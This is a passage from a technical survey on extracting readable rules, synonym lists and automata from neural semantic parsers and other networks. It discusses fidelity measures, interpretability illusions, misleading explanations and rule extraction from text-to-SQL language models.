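There are reasons to expect only a small improvement. Filling gaps in a word list helped the Analyza team a great deal, but those words came from users' questions, and the Neural Programmer's small vocabulary leaves out the rare words that developers tend to miss. The parser was also already slightly more accurate than a single Neural Programmer. Dhamdhere and colleagues' hand-written rules correctly answered 35.22% of the WikiTableQuestions test questions without any machine learning. The two may well have answered different questions correctly, though, so the network could still help.

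A fair test would add the sorted entries to the parser and count the questions it newly gets right and newly gets wrong. It would also need to compare them with the same number of entries from a source that takes less work, such as the words in the training questions that the parser most often fails to match. Dhamdhere and colleagues' parser already lists these words for its developers.

*Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker* (2018) proposes the reverse of extracting synonyms from a network. It describes training a neural parser first on a lexicon, a list that pairs phrases with pieces of program. For example, "is influenced by" is paired with the matching relation in Freebase, a large database of facts. The training is meant to carry over to similar phrases, so that an entry for "locate in" also helps with "located at".

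### Learning only the missing matches

Dhamdhere and colleagues improved their parser with machine learning, but used it for only one task. Hand-written rules contain all the parsing logic, and a small neural network fills in a piece only when the rules detect that one is missing. The researchers call this abductive matching, after abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it.

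Their main example is the question "in what movie was barton also the producer?", asked about a table of Mischa Barton's films with the columns Year, Title, Role and Notes. The parser handles it as follows.

1. It prepares the table by recognising dates, times, units and sports scores, and by separating out any row of totals that it can easily recognise.
2. It compares the question's words with the table and with a list of intent words, allowing for different endings and misspellings. "Producer" matches a cell that contains "also producer". "Movie" matches nothing, so the parser marks it as a placeholder.
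3. A hand-written grammar combines the matches into candidate interpretations, 8.7 per question on average in training, and the parser ranks them.
4. The parser identifies the type of question and checks whether it has everything that this type requires. "What" suggests a lookup, which needs a row and a column. "Producer" supplies the row, but the column is missing.
5. The neural network chooses a column. For "movie" it should choose Title.
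6. The parser converts the completed interpretation into a database query and runs it.

WikiTableQuestions gives only answers, so Dhamdhere and colleagues had to create training examples for step 5. When a training question lacked a column, they tried every column in the table and ran the resulting queries. If exactly one column led to the right answer, they kept it as the correct match. They discarded the question if several columns worked, as can happen with "how many movies did barton act in?" when Title and Role have the same number of distinct values. Of the 14,152 training questions, 1,392 yielded a usable example.

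The network is simple enough to inspect directly. It represents each word as a list of 50 numbers, adds up the lists for the unmatched words in the question, and does the same for the words in each column heading. The score for a column is the dot product of the two sums:

$$\mathrm{score}(W, c) = \Big(\sum_{w \in W} e_w\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_{v \in c} e_v\Big) = \sum_{w \in W} \sum_{v \in c} e_w \cdot e_v$$

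$W$ is the set of unmatched words, $c$ is the set of words in the heading, and $e_w$ is the list of numbers for word $w$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each pair of words contributes a separate term to the sum on the right-hand side, so a developer can calculate the contribution of "movie" and "title" without an attribution method. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose a simple sum over an LSTM because the sum is easier to interpret.

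The learned matches are contextual synonyms for column names. The correct ones include "who" for Name (114 times), "country" for Nation (38 times) and "film" for Title (13 times). The wrong ones are often close to correct. The network matched "size" to a column for area when the correct column was the diagonal, and "tier" to Division instead of Level.

With this step, accuracy on the test questions rose from 35.22% to 40.42%, or about 226 more correct answers out of 4,344. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that always guessing the leftmost text column would have achieved a third of the gain, which leaves about 3.5 points for the learned matches. In 2017 they believed 40.42% was the best published result, ahead of 38.7% for a parser with a neural ranking step. Other parsers soon beat it, and parsers trained only on answers have since passed 50%.

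The main advantage is that the parser records whether each match was exact or approximate, or came from a hand-written rule or the network. It can therefore show a user that it took "movie" to mean Title, and show a developer which part of an interpretation was a guess. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that accuracy alone undervalues this, because the benchmark doesn't penalise a confident wrong answer more than no answer.

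The network learns only about columns, so people still have to write everything else, including the words for operators. Dhamdhere and colleagues considered teaching it that "did not swim" corresponds to a cell containing "DNS", but such pairs were too rare in the training data.

A similar procedure might work for operators. A developer could try each operator for an unmatched word and keep only the questions where exactly one operator gives the right answer. On a medal table sorted by gold, both `first` and `max` return the right nation, so the developer would discard the question. The Neural Programmer had no such filter, which may be why it linked "gold" with `first`.

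### Learning the word list itself

Training can also produce a readable word list directly. *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2012; first appeared in 2005) did this for questions about databases of US geography and job listings. The training data paired each sentence with its correct program but didn't indicate which words corresponded to which parts of the program.

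For "Utah borders Idaho", the program is borders(utah, idaho). The algorithm first pairs every phrase in the sentence with every piece of meaning it can extract from the program. This produces the right entries along with absurd ones, such as "borders" meaning Idaho. It then parses the sentence with all these entries and keeps only those used in the most probable parse that gives the correct program. After doing this for every sentence, it adjusts the weights of the entries and repeats the process. On the geography questions, this reduced the average number of candidate entries per sentence from 393.8 to 5.1.

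Each entry has a single weight, and the probability of a parse is proportional to

$$e^{\sum_j \theta_j n_j}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight of entry $j$ and $n_j$ is the number of times the parse uses it. A wrong pairing seldom helps with other sentences, so it has little chance to gain weight.

The entries with the highest weights in one run include "the largest" for the maximum of size, "the highest" for the maximum of elevation, and "run through" for the relation between a river and a state. Each entry specifies what it combines with. "The largest" needs a noun on its right, so "the largest state" is the state with the greatest area. The trigger lists have no such conditions, so a person had to supply them for "after".

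The learned list compared well with a hand-written one. On the geography questions, the parser was right 96.25% of the time when it produced a program, and it answered 79.29% of all questions correctly. COCKTAIL, an earlier system that started with an extensive hand-written lexicon, scored 89.92% and 79.40% on the same measures. The comparison is approximate because the two systems were tested on different splits of the data.

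The two figures for Zettlemoyer and Collins imply that their parser gave no answer to about 18% of the questions. One reason is that its entries require a strict word order. It couldn't parse "Through which states does the Mississippi run" because no entry allowed "run" to combine with a "through" at the start of the sentence. A developer can at least trace a failure like this to a missing type of entry.

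However, producing the readable list requires someone to write a correct program for every training sentence, and WikiTableQuestions doesn't include any. The entries are also specific to one database. "The highest" refers to elevation in a geography database, but in a table of football matches it might refer to attendance. And the entries are written in formal logic, which a developer can read but most users could not.

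### Choosing rules by similar questions

The parser in *Macro Grammars and Holistic Triggering for Efficient Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, Pasupat and Liang, 2017) also learns from answers alone. It stores whole program patterns, called macros, with the questions that led to them, rather than tying rules to particular phrases.

Suppose the parser has found a program for "Who ranked right after Turkey?" that finds the row whose Nation is Turkey, moves to the next row and prints its Nation. The parser turns this program into a macro by replacing the names with blanks. The macro finds the row where column A contains entry B, moves to the next row and prints its entry in column A. It must still search and print from the same column, but it now works on any table.

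For each new question, the parser finds the 40 most similar stored questions and tries only their macros. To measure similarity, it drops uncommon nouns and words like "the", then counts the words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one question into the other. "Who took office right after Uriah Forrest?" is therefore close to the question about Turkey. The parser then fills in the blanks in different ways, and a separate trained model ranks the results.

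Comparing whole questions helps with phrases that have several uses, such as "how many". For example, one neighbour of "How many more passengers flew to Los Angeles than to Saskatoon in 2013?" is "How many more Hungarians live in the Serbian Banat region than Romanians in 1910?", and both require subtraction. The method can also handle words it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues point out that "Who is X, John or Y" can lead to the right macro even if X and Y are unknown.

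The parser answered 43.7% of the test questions correctly, and 42.7% without macros. Pasupat and Liang's 2015 parser reached 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from other changes, such as a broader set of possible programs. The macros mainly made the parser faster, cutting the average time per question from 1,150 to 70 milliseconds. When Zhang and colleagues tried every macro on every question instead of only those from similar questions, accuracy on the development data fell only from 40.4% to 40.1%, but the parser took about five times as long.

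There are only 123 macros, and the 34 most common cover 90% of the programs the parser found that gave the right answers. Zhang and colleagues could explain 29 of those 34 in plain terms, so in a few minutes a developer can read most of what the parser can do.

It is much harder to see why the parser chose a particular macro. No entry links "after" to the next row. The choice depends on 40 neighbouring questions and a ranking model with many weights, so a developer can't correct a mistake by deleting one word from a list.

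A readable macro may also be attached to the wrong questions. The parser found a program with the right answer for 75.6% of the training questions. But when Zhang and colleagues checked 300 training questions by hand, the top program that gave the right answer had the right meaning for only 48.7% of them. Roughly a third of the programs that gave the right answer were probably right by luck.

One of their examples is "Who got the same number of silvers as France?" In their medal table, France and Ukraine are in the first two rows, with one silver each, so a program that prints the nation listed after France gives the right answer. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that the Neural Programmer can't handle questions about which nation won the same number of medals as another, because it lacks the necessary comparison. But nations with equal totals are often in adjacent rows of a sorted medal table,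 so `next` would sometimes have given the correct answer in training. This may explain why "same" is on the network's list for `next`. If a developer copied "same" into a parser as a word for `next`, the rule would work only when the matching nation happened to be in the next row.

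## Can a set of rules stand in for a whole network?

A developer who extracts synonyms from a network can keep the useful ones and ignore the rest. But rules that replace the whole network must give an output for every input, and they should reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct outputs. Researchers usually judge such rules by fidelity, the share of inputs for which the rules and the network give the same output. Several methods score above 90% on small problems, but a high score can be easier to achieve than it seems.

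### Reading the weights or querying a black box

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed the early methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, and researchers still use their classification. Decompositional methods examine the network's weights and describe its units one by one. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. Some methods do both.

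Reading the weights can sometimes prove that a rule holds. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* obtains if-then rules by tracing ranges of values through a network. Suppose a unit doubles its first input, subtracts its second, and fires if the result is above 1. If the first input is between 0.8 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.5, the result must be between 1.1 and 2. This proves that the unit fires for every input in those ranges, which sampling inputs could not do.

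In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) also read the weights, but they first built human-written rules into the network. They then trained it on examples and extracted a corrected version of the rules. They report that the extracted rules closely matched the network's accuracy and that people could understand them. Starting from known rules presumably helps because each unit has a meaning before training begins, whereas the Neural Programmer's LSTM starts with random weights.

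Black-box methods need only inputs and outputs, so they work on a network of any design. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, could even describe a system that isn't a neural network. But the rules can only be as good as the inputs used to fit them.

### Why rules multiply

Even a single unit can need a surprising number of rules. Suppose a unit has ten inputs, each either on or off, and fires when at least five are on. If rules can only join conditions with "and", each rule has to name five inputs, as in "if inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are on, the unit fires". There is one such rule for every way of choosing five inputs from ten:

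$$\binom{10}{5} = \frac{10!}{5!\,5!} = 252$$

All 252 rules are necessary. When exactly five inputs are on, the only rule that applies is the one naming those five, so deleting it would leave that case uncovered. A shorter rule that names four inputs would be wrong whenever only those four are on.

An m-of-n rule replaces the whole set with one line, such as "if at least 5 of these 10 inputs are on, the unit fires". Joining "how" and "many" with "and" or "or" also gives an m-of-n rule, since "and" means 2 of 2 and "or" means 1 of 2. For the Neural Programmer, a rule for `count` might require at least two of "how", "many", "number" and "total", which would cover six pairs of words.

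The single line is exact only because all ten inputs count equally. If input A counts for 3, inputs B, C and D count for 1 each, and the unit needs a total of 3, the rule becomes "A, or all of B, C and D". When the weights are all different, the list can become long again.

Adding layers can make the set of rules much larger. If another unit fires only when two of these 5-of-10 units fire, and the two have separate inputs, describing it in terms of the original inputs takes 252 × 252 = 63,504 conjunctions. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), methods that trace rules back through the layers typically work only on very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of input attributes.

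Another approach is to design a network to be readable from the start. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) proposes networks in which each neuron can correspond exactly to a logical formula, and argues that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". That claim is too strong in general, since the rule "5 of 10" describes its unit perfectly. The proposal also doesn't help anyone who needs to understand an existing network, and an exact formula can still be too long to read.

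### Growing a tree from queries

TREPAN describes a network with a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests that leads to an output. It builds the tree as follows.

1. The network labels its own training examples. The correct labels no longer matter, because the aim is to copy the network.
2. The tree starts as a single node. At each stage, TREPAN expands the node where it can gain the most fidelity, using the score $\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$. Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that receives 40% of the inputs and agrees on 70% of them scores 0.12. One that receives 10% and agrees on half scores 0.05, so it has to wait.
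3. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples before it chooses a test for the node. If too few training examples reach the node, it makes up more that satisfy all the earlier tests, and the network labels them.
4. TREPAN finds the best test of a single feature, then tries to improve it by turning it into an m-of-n test. It adds one condition at a time, and each time it can either keep m as it is or raise it by one.
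5. A branch ends when almost all the examples that reach it have the same output. The whole tree stops growing at 15 tests.

Because TREPAN makes up examples, it has an advantage over ordinary tree-learning programs, which run short of data near the bottom of a tree. But it draws each feature's value separately, so its examples can combine values that never occur together. This might be tolerable for medical records, but choosing each word of a question separately would mostly produce nonsense.

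Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems, including recognizing promoters, which are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

| Problem | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Tests in tree | Conditions in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
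| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

The trees are small enough to read in a few minutes. C4.5, a standard program that learned directly from the data, needed an average of 155 tests for the protein-coding problem and was slightly less accurate, at 90.3%.

The figures also show how well the trees reproduce the networks' mistakes. With only two possible outputs, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On the promoter problem, they disagree on 14.3% of examples, and the network is 3 points more accurate. The tree must therefore be right where the network is wrong on (14.3 − 3)/2, or about 5.7%, of examples. Since the network is wrong on only 9.4%, the tree fails to reproduce about 60% of its mistakes, and someone studying the tree to learn why the network goes wrong would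 often be misled. By the same calculation, the heart disease tree reproduces about 90% of its network's mistakes, even though the two trees' fidelity scores are only 8 points apart.

### Phrase rules from an LSTM

*Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) presents the closest counterpart to a synonym list, a list of phrases extracted from LSTMs that classified reviews as positive or negative. For example, "well worth your time" and "funny and touching" have different meanings, but both lead the network to classify a review as positive, so they are contextual synonyms in the sense used for operators.

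To score a phrase, Murdoch and Szlam divide the network's output among the words of the review. If $c_j$ is the LSTM's memory after word $j$, the score for class $i$ before the final softmax is a product with one factor per word:

$$e^{W_i h_T} = \prod_{j=1}^{T} \beta_{i,j}, \qquad \beta_{i,j} = \exp\!\big(W_i\,(o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1}))\big)$$

Here $h_T$ is the LSTM's summary of the whole review, $W_i$ holds the weights for class $i$, and $o_T$ determines how much of the memory reaches the output. Each word's factor depends on how much the memory changed when the LSTM processed it. Multiplying the factors adds up these changes, and the intermediate memories cancel, so the result is exact. A factor above 1 favours the class, and a factor below 1 counts against it.

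This version gives a word full credit even if the LSTM later erases what it stored from that word. Murdoch and Szlam therefore made a second version that reduces each word's contribution according to how much the network later forgets.

They then looked for phrases of one to five words with high factors. For each phrase, they divided its average contribution to "positive" over all its occurrences by its average contribution to "negative". If a phrase multiplies the positive score by 0.5 on average and the negative score by 6, it favours "negative" by a ratio of 12. Sorting the phrases by this ratio gives an ordered list of rules. A simple program goes down the list until it finds a phrase that occurs in the review, then returns that phrase's class.

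The ordering resolves conflicts that the Neural Programmer's trigger lists leave unresolved. A list for a table parser could put "most number of" above "number", so that "Which country won the most number of medals?" would trigger `max` rather than `count`. The phrases also preserve word order, at least over short distances.

On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the LSTM was right 95.3% of the time and the best phrase list 86.5%. Murdoch and Szlam don't report fidelity, but it must be between 81.8% and 91.2%. The list and the LSTM are both right on at least 81.8% of reviews, and they can't agree on more than 91.2% because their accuracies differ by 8.8 points. Murdoch and Szlam also don't report how many phrases the list contains, so it's hard to say whether a person could read it all.

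The result was weaker for single sentences from film reviews, where the LSTM scored 87.3% and the best list scored 77.4%. Murdoch and Szlam quote a score of 82.6% from earlier work for a simple statistical classifier based only on which words occur. A developer who only wants readable rules for sorting film reviews might do better to learn them directly from the data.

Many of the list's errors come from missing context. "Gets the job done" is usually praise, but one reviewer wrote "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental". The LSTM correctly classified this as negative, but the list didn't. Another review called a film a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", and the list stopped at "mess".

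Murdoch and Szlam also applied the method to questions about films, which an LSTM answered by picking a name from a Wikipedia article. The phrases in these rules can contain a blank, as in "written by" followed by any name. The rules answered 74.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.1% for the LSTM. They did best on questions whose answers are phrased in a standard way in the articles, such as who directed a film, where they scored 86% and the LSTM scored 88%. Some rules depend on particular names. One of the top phrases for finding an actor is "starring Ben Affleck", which reflects the choice of films in the collection more than how English works.

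### Automata from queries and counterexamples

Unlike a phrase list, which ignores everything after the first match, an automaton processes the whole input. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them with each symbol, and accepts or rejects the input according to its final state. To check that brackets balance up to a depth of two, it needs one state each for zero, one and two open brackets, and a fourth for inputs that have already failed the check. Each extra level of nesting needs another state.

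Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract automata from recurrent networks using L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from a teacher. The teacher must judge whether a given string is acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct, and give a counterexample if it isn't. A trained network can easily do the first by classifying the string. But checking a whole automaton would mean comparing it with the network on infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues approximate that step.

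1. L* collects the network's verdicts on various strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits them.
2. The program builds a cruder automaton by grouping the network's internal states. At first, they are all in one group.
3. It explores the two automata side by side, looking for a string on which they differ.
4. The network classifies that string. If L*'s automaton was wrong, the string becomes a counterexample and L* revises its proposal. If the crude automaton was wrong, the program splits one of its groups.
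5. The search ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

The method queries the network and uses its internal states. Every counterexample is a real difference between the automaton and the network, so L* only adds states that the network's behaviour justifies.

A set of rules can stand in very well for a simple network. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on random three-letter languages, choosing languages that a ten-state automaton can describe. Eight of the nine extracted automata had ten or eleven states, and agreement with the networks averaged at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 letters. An older method, which divides every dimension of the network's state into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing.

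How well an extracted automaton matches its network depends heavily on the search for counterexamples. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from two networks trained on balanced brackets with letters in between. With their own search method, the automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings and handled nesting up to a depth of eight. When they searched by trying random strings instead, agreement was 87.1% for one network and 94.2% for the other, and the automata handled depths of only two and three. Their method also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, though that network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings.

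Trying to extract rules from a network can expose its errors even when the rules describe it poorly. Weiss and colleagues studied a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but their extraction method found within seconds that it also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which lack an @. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The method didn't produce a good automaton, however. The last complete one it proposed had 134 states and did little better than guessing on the training strings. They suspect that no small automaton describes this network.

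The largest alphabet in these experiments had 38 symbols. L* must learn what every symbol does in every state, so with the Neural Programmer's vocabulary of about a thousand words, even a ten-state automaton would have about 10,000 transitions. Nobody could understand that many without grouping words that act alike, as contextual synonyms do.

In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, Da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars that can describe nesting of any depth. Their method needs only the network's accept-or-reject decisions, so it also works on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They check a proposed grammar against random samples instead of the network's internal states. Weiss and colleagues' results suggest that random checks can miss rare errors, although sampling nested structures should work better than sampling random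 strings.

Da Silva and Yovine also noticed that the method they built on queries a network only with well-formed inputs, so it can't detect anything unusual the network does with other inputs. They sample more widely to estimate how far the network departs from a grammar of this kind.

### When one output dominates

The simplest way to get a high fidelity score is to always predict the most common output. If a network gives the same output for 90% of inputs, a rule that always predicts that output has 90% fidelity, even though it ignores the input. Similarly, the rule "always end with `print`" would match the last step in about 69% of the programs the Neural Programmer used to answer correctly.

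This also happened in practice. When Weiss and colleagues tried a simpler, clustering-based extraction method on the email network, they got an automaton that rejects every string. Almost no random string looks like an email address, so this automaton would probably score close to 100% on random strings.

One remedy is to measure fidelity separately for each output. The rule "always that output" then scores 100% on the common output and 0% on the others. Another is to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance, as in a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa:

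$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the rules and the network gave each output just as often as they do now, but independently of each other. For the constant rule, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. Suppose a better rule also recognises half of the rare cases and raises no false alarms. Its fidelity is 95%, only 5 points higher, but $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and kappa rises to about 0.64.

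Craven and Shavlik's tables don't include such a correction. On a balanced problem, the network's most common output can't make up a very large share of the total, but readers can't tell how close a rule that always gives that output would come to a score like 94.1%.

### Agreement that holds only in familiar conditions

A description can agree with the network on every output in the test data, common or rare, and still fail on a new kind of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this by training small transformers to predict the next bracket in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified each network's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each position draws on earlier ones, and compared the simplified network with the original.

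They simplified it in three ways. The first kept only the few directions along which the attention mechanism's numbers vary most. The second replaced those numbers with the nearest of a small set of typical values, much like older methods that extract rules from recurrent networks by clustering their states. The third made each position attend only to the earlier position with the highest score.

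A simplified network that kept only four dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have greatly underestimated what the original had learned.

The opposite error also occurred when the simplified network attended to a single position. It behaved like the original on new bracket patterns, but on deeper nesting it slightly exceeded the original's accuracy of about 75%. A safety check on the simplified network would therefore have been too optimistic about the original.

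Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplifications keep coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even is often enough for easy cases, but the network uses finer distinctions in harder ones.

They found a similar problem in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was especially large for words that had already appeared in the same function, where simplifying one component of the network reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, so some changes in the code lower agreement and others don't.

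These simplified networks are not if-then rules, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time in small models. But rules can fail for the same reason. A description fitted to a sample can leave out anything the sample didn't require, such as the difference between `first` and `max` on medal tables in rank order.

### Rules that match the network and mislead people

When two features always occur together, a rule can use the wrong one without losing any fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with a model that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal in the data. The model outputs 1 if $x_2 \ge 0$, but the rule given to explain it uses $x_1 \ge 0$ instead. The rule has perfect fidelity even though it uses the wrong input. If $x_2$ is something the model shouldn't use, such as a person's race, someone reading the rule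 won't see that the model uses it.

They then tested whether such explanations would change people's minds. Using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, they built a model that predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. The model is itself a set of readable if-then rules. It uses race and gender, which almost all the law students in the study had said should be left out. The students considered a defendant's previous jail terms and missed court dates relevant, but the model doesn't use either.

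Lakkaraju and Bastani produced three sets of rules that describe this model. They showed each of 41 law students either the model or one of the sets of rules and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
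| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with criminal history but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

"Criminal history" here means previous jail terms and missed court dates. The fidelity scores are within 2 points of one another, so a reader could hardly tell from them that one description leads to distrust and another to approval. Lakkaraju and Bastani had even told the students that the explanations showed only correlations.

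Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference as large as 10% versus 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately set their program to leave race and gender out of the misleading rules. An ordinary extraction method has no such setting, but that doesn't prevent it from choosing a misleading rule when several rules fit the data equally well. A method that favours short rules will choose the shortest of them, whether or not it is misleading.

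Letting people ask questions may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other law students a tool for exploring different descriptions of the same model, such as how it treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show much, and the tool helps most when users already have some idea what to ask.

### How far do altered inputs help?

The obvious response is to measure fidelity on inputs that break the usual patterns. For example, when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is −1, Lakkaraju and Bastani's model outputs 0 but the explanation predicts 1. In the bail example, a tester could change only a defendant's race. If the model's prediction changes, rules that don't mention race can't fully describe the model. Pasupat and Liang's altered tables similarly expose programs that give the right answer by luck.

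If the altered input makes sense, a failure on such a test is strong evidence that the rules are wrong, and it often shows where. Searching for disagreements is usually better than testing random inputs, as it was for the email network.

Passing the test is less informative, because the test may not include the kinds of input on which the description fails. Friedman and colleagues' single-position attention passed on new bracket patterns but failed on deeper nesting, so testing only new patterns would have missed the failure. They expect that fitting the description to some of the unusual inputs would reduce some of the gaps, but they point out that a simplification can still drop a feature that matters for unusual inputs if it is very faint in the network's internal numbers.

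Random testing can at least put an upper limit on how often the rules disagree with the network. If they disagree on 1% or more of inputs, the chance that they match on all 299 random inputs is at most $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. After 299 matches, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that the disagreement rate is below 1%, but only for inputs drawn from the same source as the test inputs.

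Proving that a rule holds for every input is much harder. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this problem is co-NP-hard when the rules can combine linear inequalities, such as "age is over 50 and income is below twice the rent". Checking a proposed counterexample takes a single run of the network, but ruling out all counterexamples may take time that grows exponentially with the network's size, and no known method avoids this in the worst case. Small networks and simple rules can still be manageable.

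Even if rules give the same answer as a network on every possible input, they may not describe the steps the network used. In the Neural Programmer's program for the gold-medal question, `prev` has no effect on the answer. Rules that predicted another `reset` in its place would match the network's answers on any table with at least two rows, but they would be wrong about which step the network selected.

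## Can rules be extracted from today's language models?

Researchers can extract readable rules for individual parts of a language model, but no published work appears to have combined them into a description of how a model turns a question into a program. Most of the rules describe attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, and most come from small models. Researchers can also train a network that converts exactly into Python code, but the code can be too long to understand.

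### Writing a query one token at a time

People now often answer questions about a table or database by giving a language model the question and the column names and having it write a query, usually in SQL, the standard database language. For "Show me all employee salaries", the query is `SELECT salary FROM employees`. The model writes the query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the question, the column names and the query so far.

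This removes several limits of the Neural Programmer. SQL can add and subtract, a query can have more than four steps, and a language model doesn't replace rare words with an "unknown" symbol. In principle, the synonyms extracted from it could include the unusual phrasings that developers leave off their own lists.

The list is also harder to extract. The Neural Programmer chooses among 15 operators at each step, so researchers can attribute the probability of `max` to the words in the question. SQL has no single token for that choice. Either of these queries finds the person with the highest score:

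- `SELECT name FROM results ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1`
- `SELECT name FROM results WHERE score = (SELECT MAX(score) FROM results)`

Suppose the word "highest" raises the probability of the first query from 0 to 0.5 and that of the second from 0 to 0.4. A researcher who looked only at the token `MAX` would miss more than half of the word's effect. To measure the whole effect, the researcher would have to add up the probabilities of every query that takes a maximum, and there are many ways to write such a query.

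Even within one query, the operation is spread over several tokens. The probability of a query is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the question with the column names and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. "Highest" and "lowest" both make `ORDER` more likely, and they only have opposite effects two or three tokens later, when the model chooses between `DESC` (descending) and `ASC` (ascending). A trigger list for `ORDER` would therefore contain both words, as if they were synonyms. By the time the model reaches `LIMIT`, the tokens before it may have made the choice nearly certain, so "highest" might get no credit there at all.

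### Synonyms in a small text-to-SQL model

In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) created a simpler setting for studying how models write queries. Their dataset has five levels of difficulty, from plain lookups to queries that join two tables. One version of the questions covers the first three levels and uses the exact names of tables and columns. Another covers all five levels and replaces 80% of the table names and half of the column names with synonyms, such as "earnings" for a column called salary. The researchers trained three existing language models on this data. The models have 33 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

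The synonyms turned out to be necessary. Harrasse and colleagues changed the names in either the question or the list of columns and found that the smallest model, trained on exact names, copied column names from the question and table names from the list. Because this shortcut works whenever the names match, the model could write correct queries without learning that "earnings" can mean salary, so there would have been few such synonyms to extract from it.

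Gan and colleagues had used the same idea in 2021 to make Spider-Syn, a version of the Spider benchmark that replaces the words for tables and columns with synonyms. Spider covers many databases with several tables each, so it is much closer to real use. But Spider-Syn doesn't test synonyms for operations, so a model could score well on it and still treat "highest" and "top" differently.

TinySQL varies the wording for some operations, using 20 phrase patterns for aggregates such as averages. Harrasse and colleagues wrote the patterns, so they know which operation each phrase should lead to, and the patterns could be used to check an extracted synonym list. They instead used the dataset to find the parts of each model that matter for writing queries.

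To do this, they gave a model pairs of prompts that differed in one element, such as a column name. For every connection in the model, they estimated how much the output would change if the connection carried its value from the other prompt. They kept the connections that were consistently important, switched off all attention heads not attached to them, and measured how much accuracy remained.

In the smallest model, 14 of the 32 heads were enough for 85.4% accuracy on the simplest queries, but the same procedure recovered only 5–10% in the larger models. Harrasse and colleagues then kept every layer that contained an important head. This meant keeping 14 of 24 layers in the 500-million-parameter model, which recovered 71.6% accuracy, and 14 of 16 in the largest. Both selections include most of the model, so they don't explain much.

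They also selected components with a second method and compared the two selections. In the first layer of one small model, the selections overlapped by 87.5%, compared with 52.6% for a random selection. In another comparison the overlap was 70%, lower than the 74.9% for a random selection. The results also varied between similar prompts. Even a reliable selection would only locate the computation, and someone would still have to work out which words trigger it and under what conditions.

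In the 500-million-parameter model, SQL keywords became likely in earlier layers and table names in later ones. This does resemble the Neural Programmer's separate choices of operator and column. Perhaps researchers could look for operator words in the layers where the keywords become likely, before the table names do.

### Rules from the weights of an attention head

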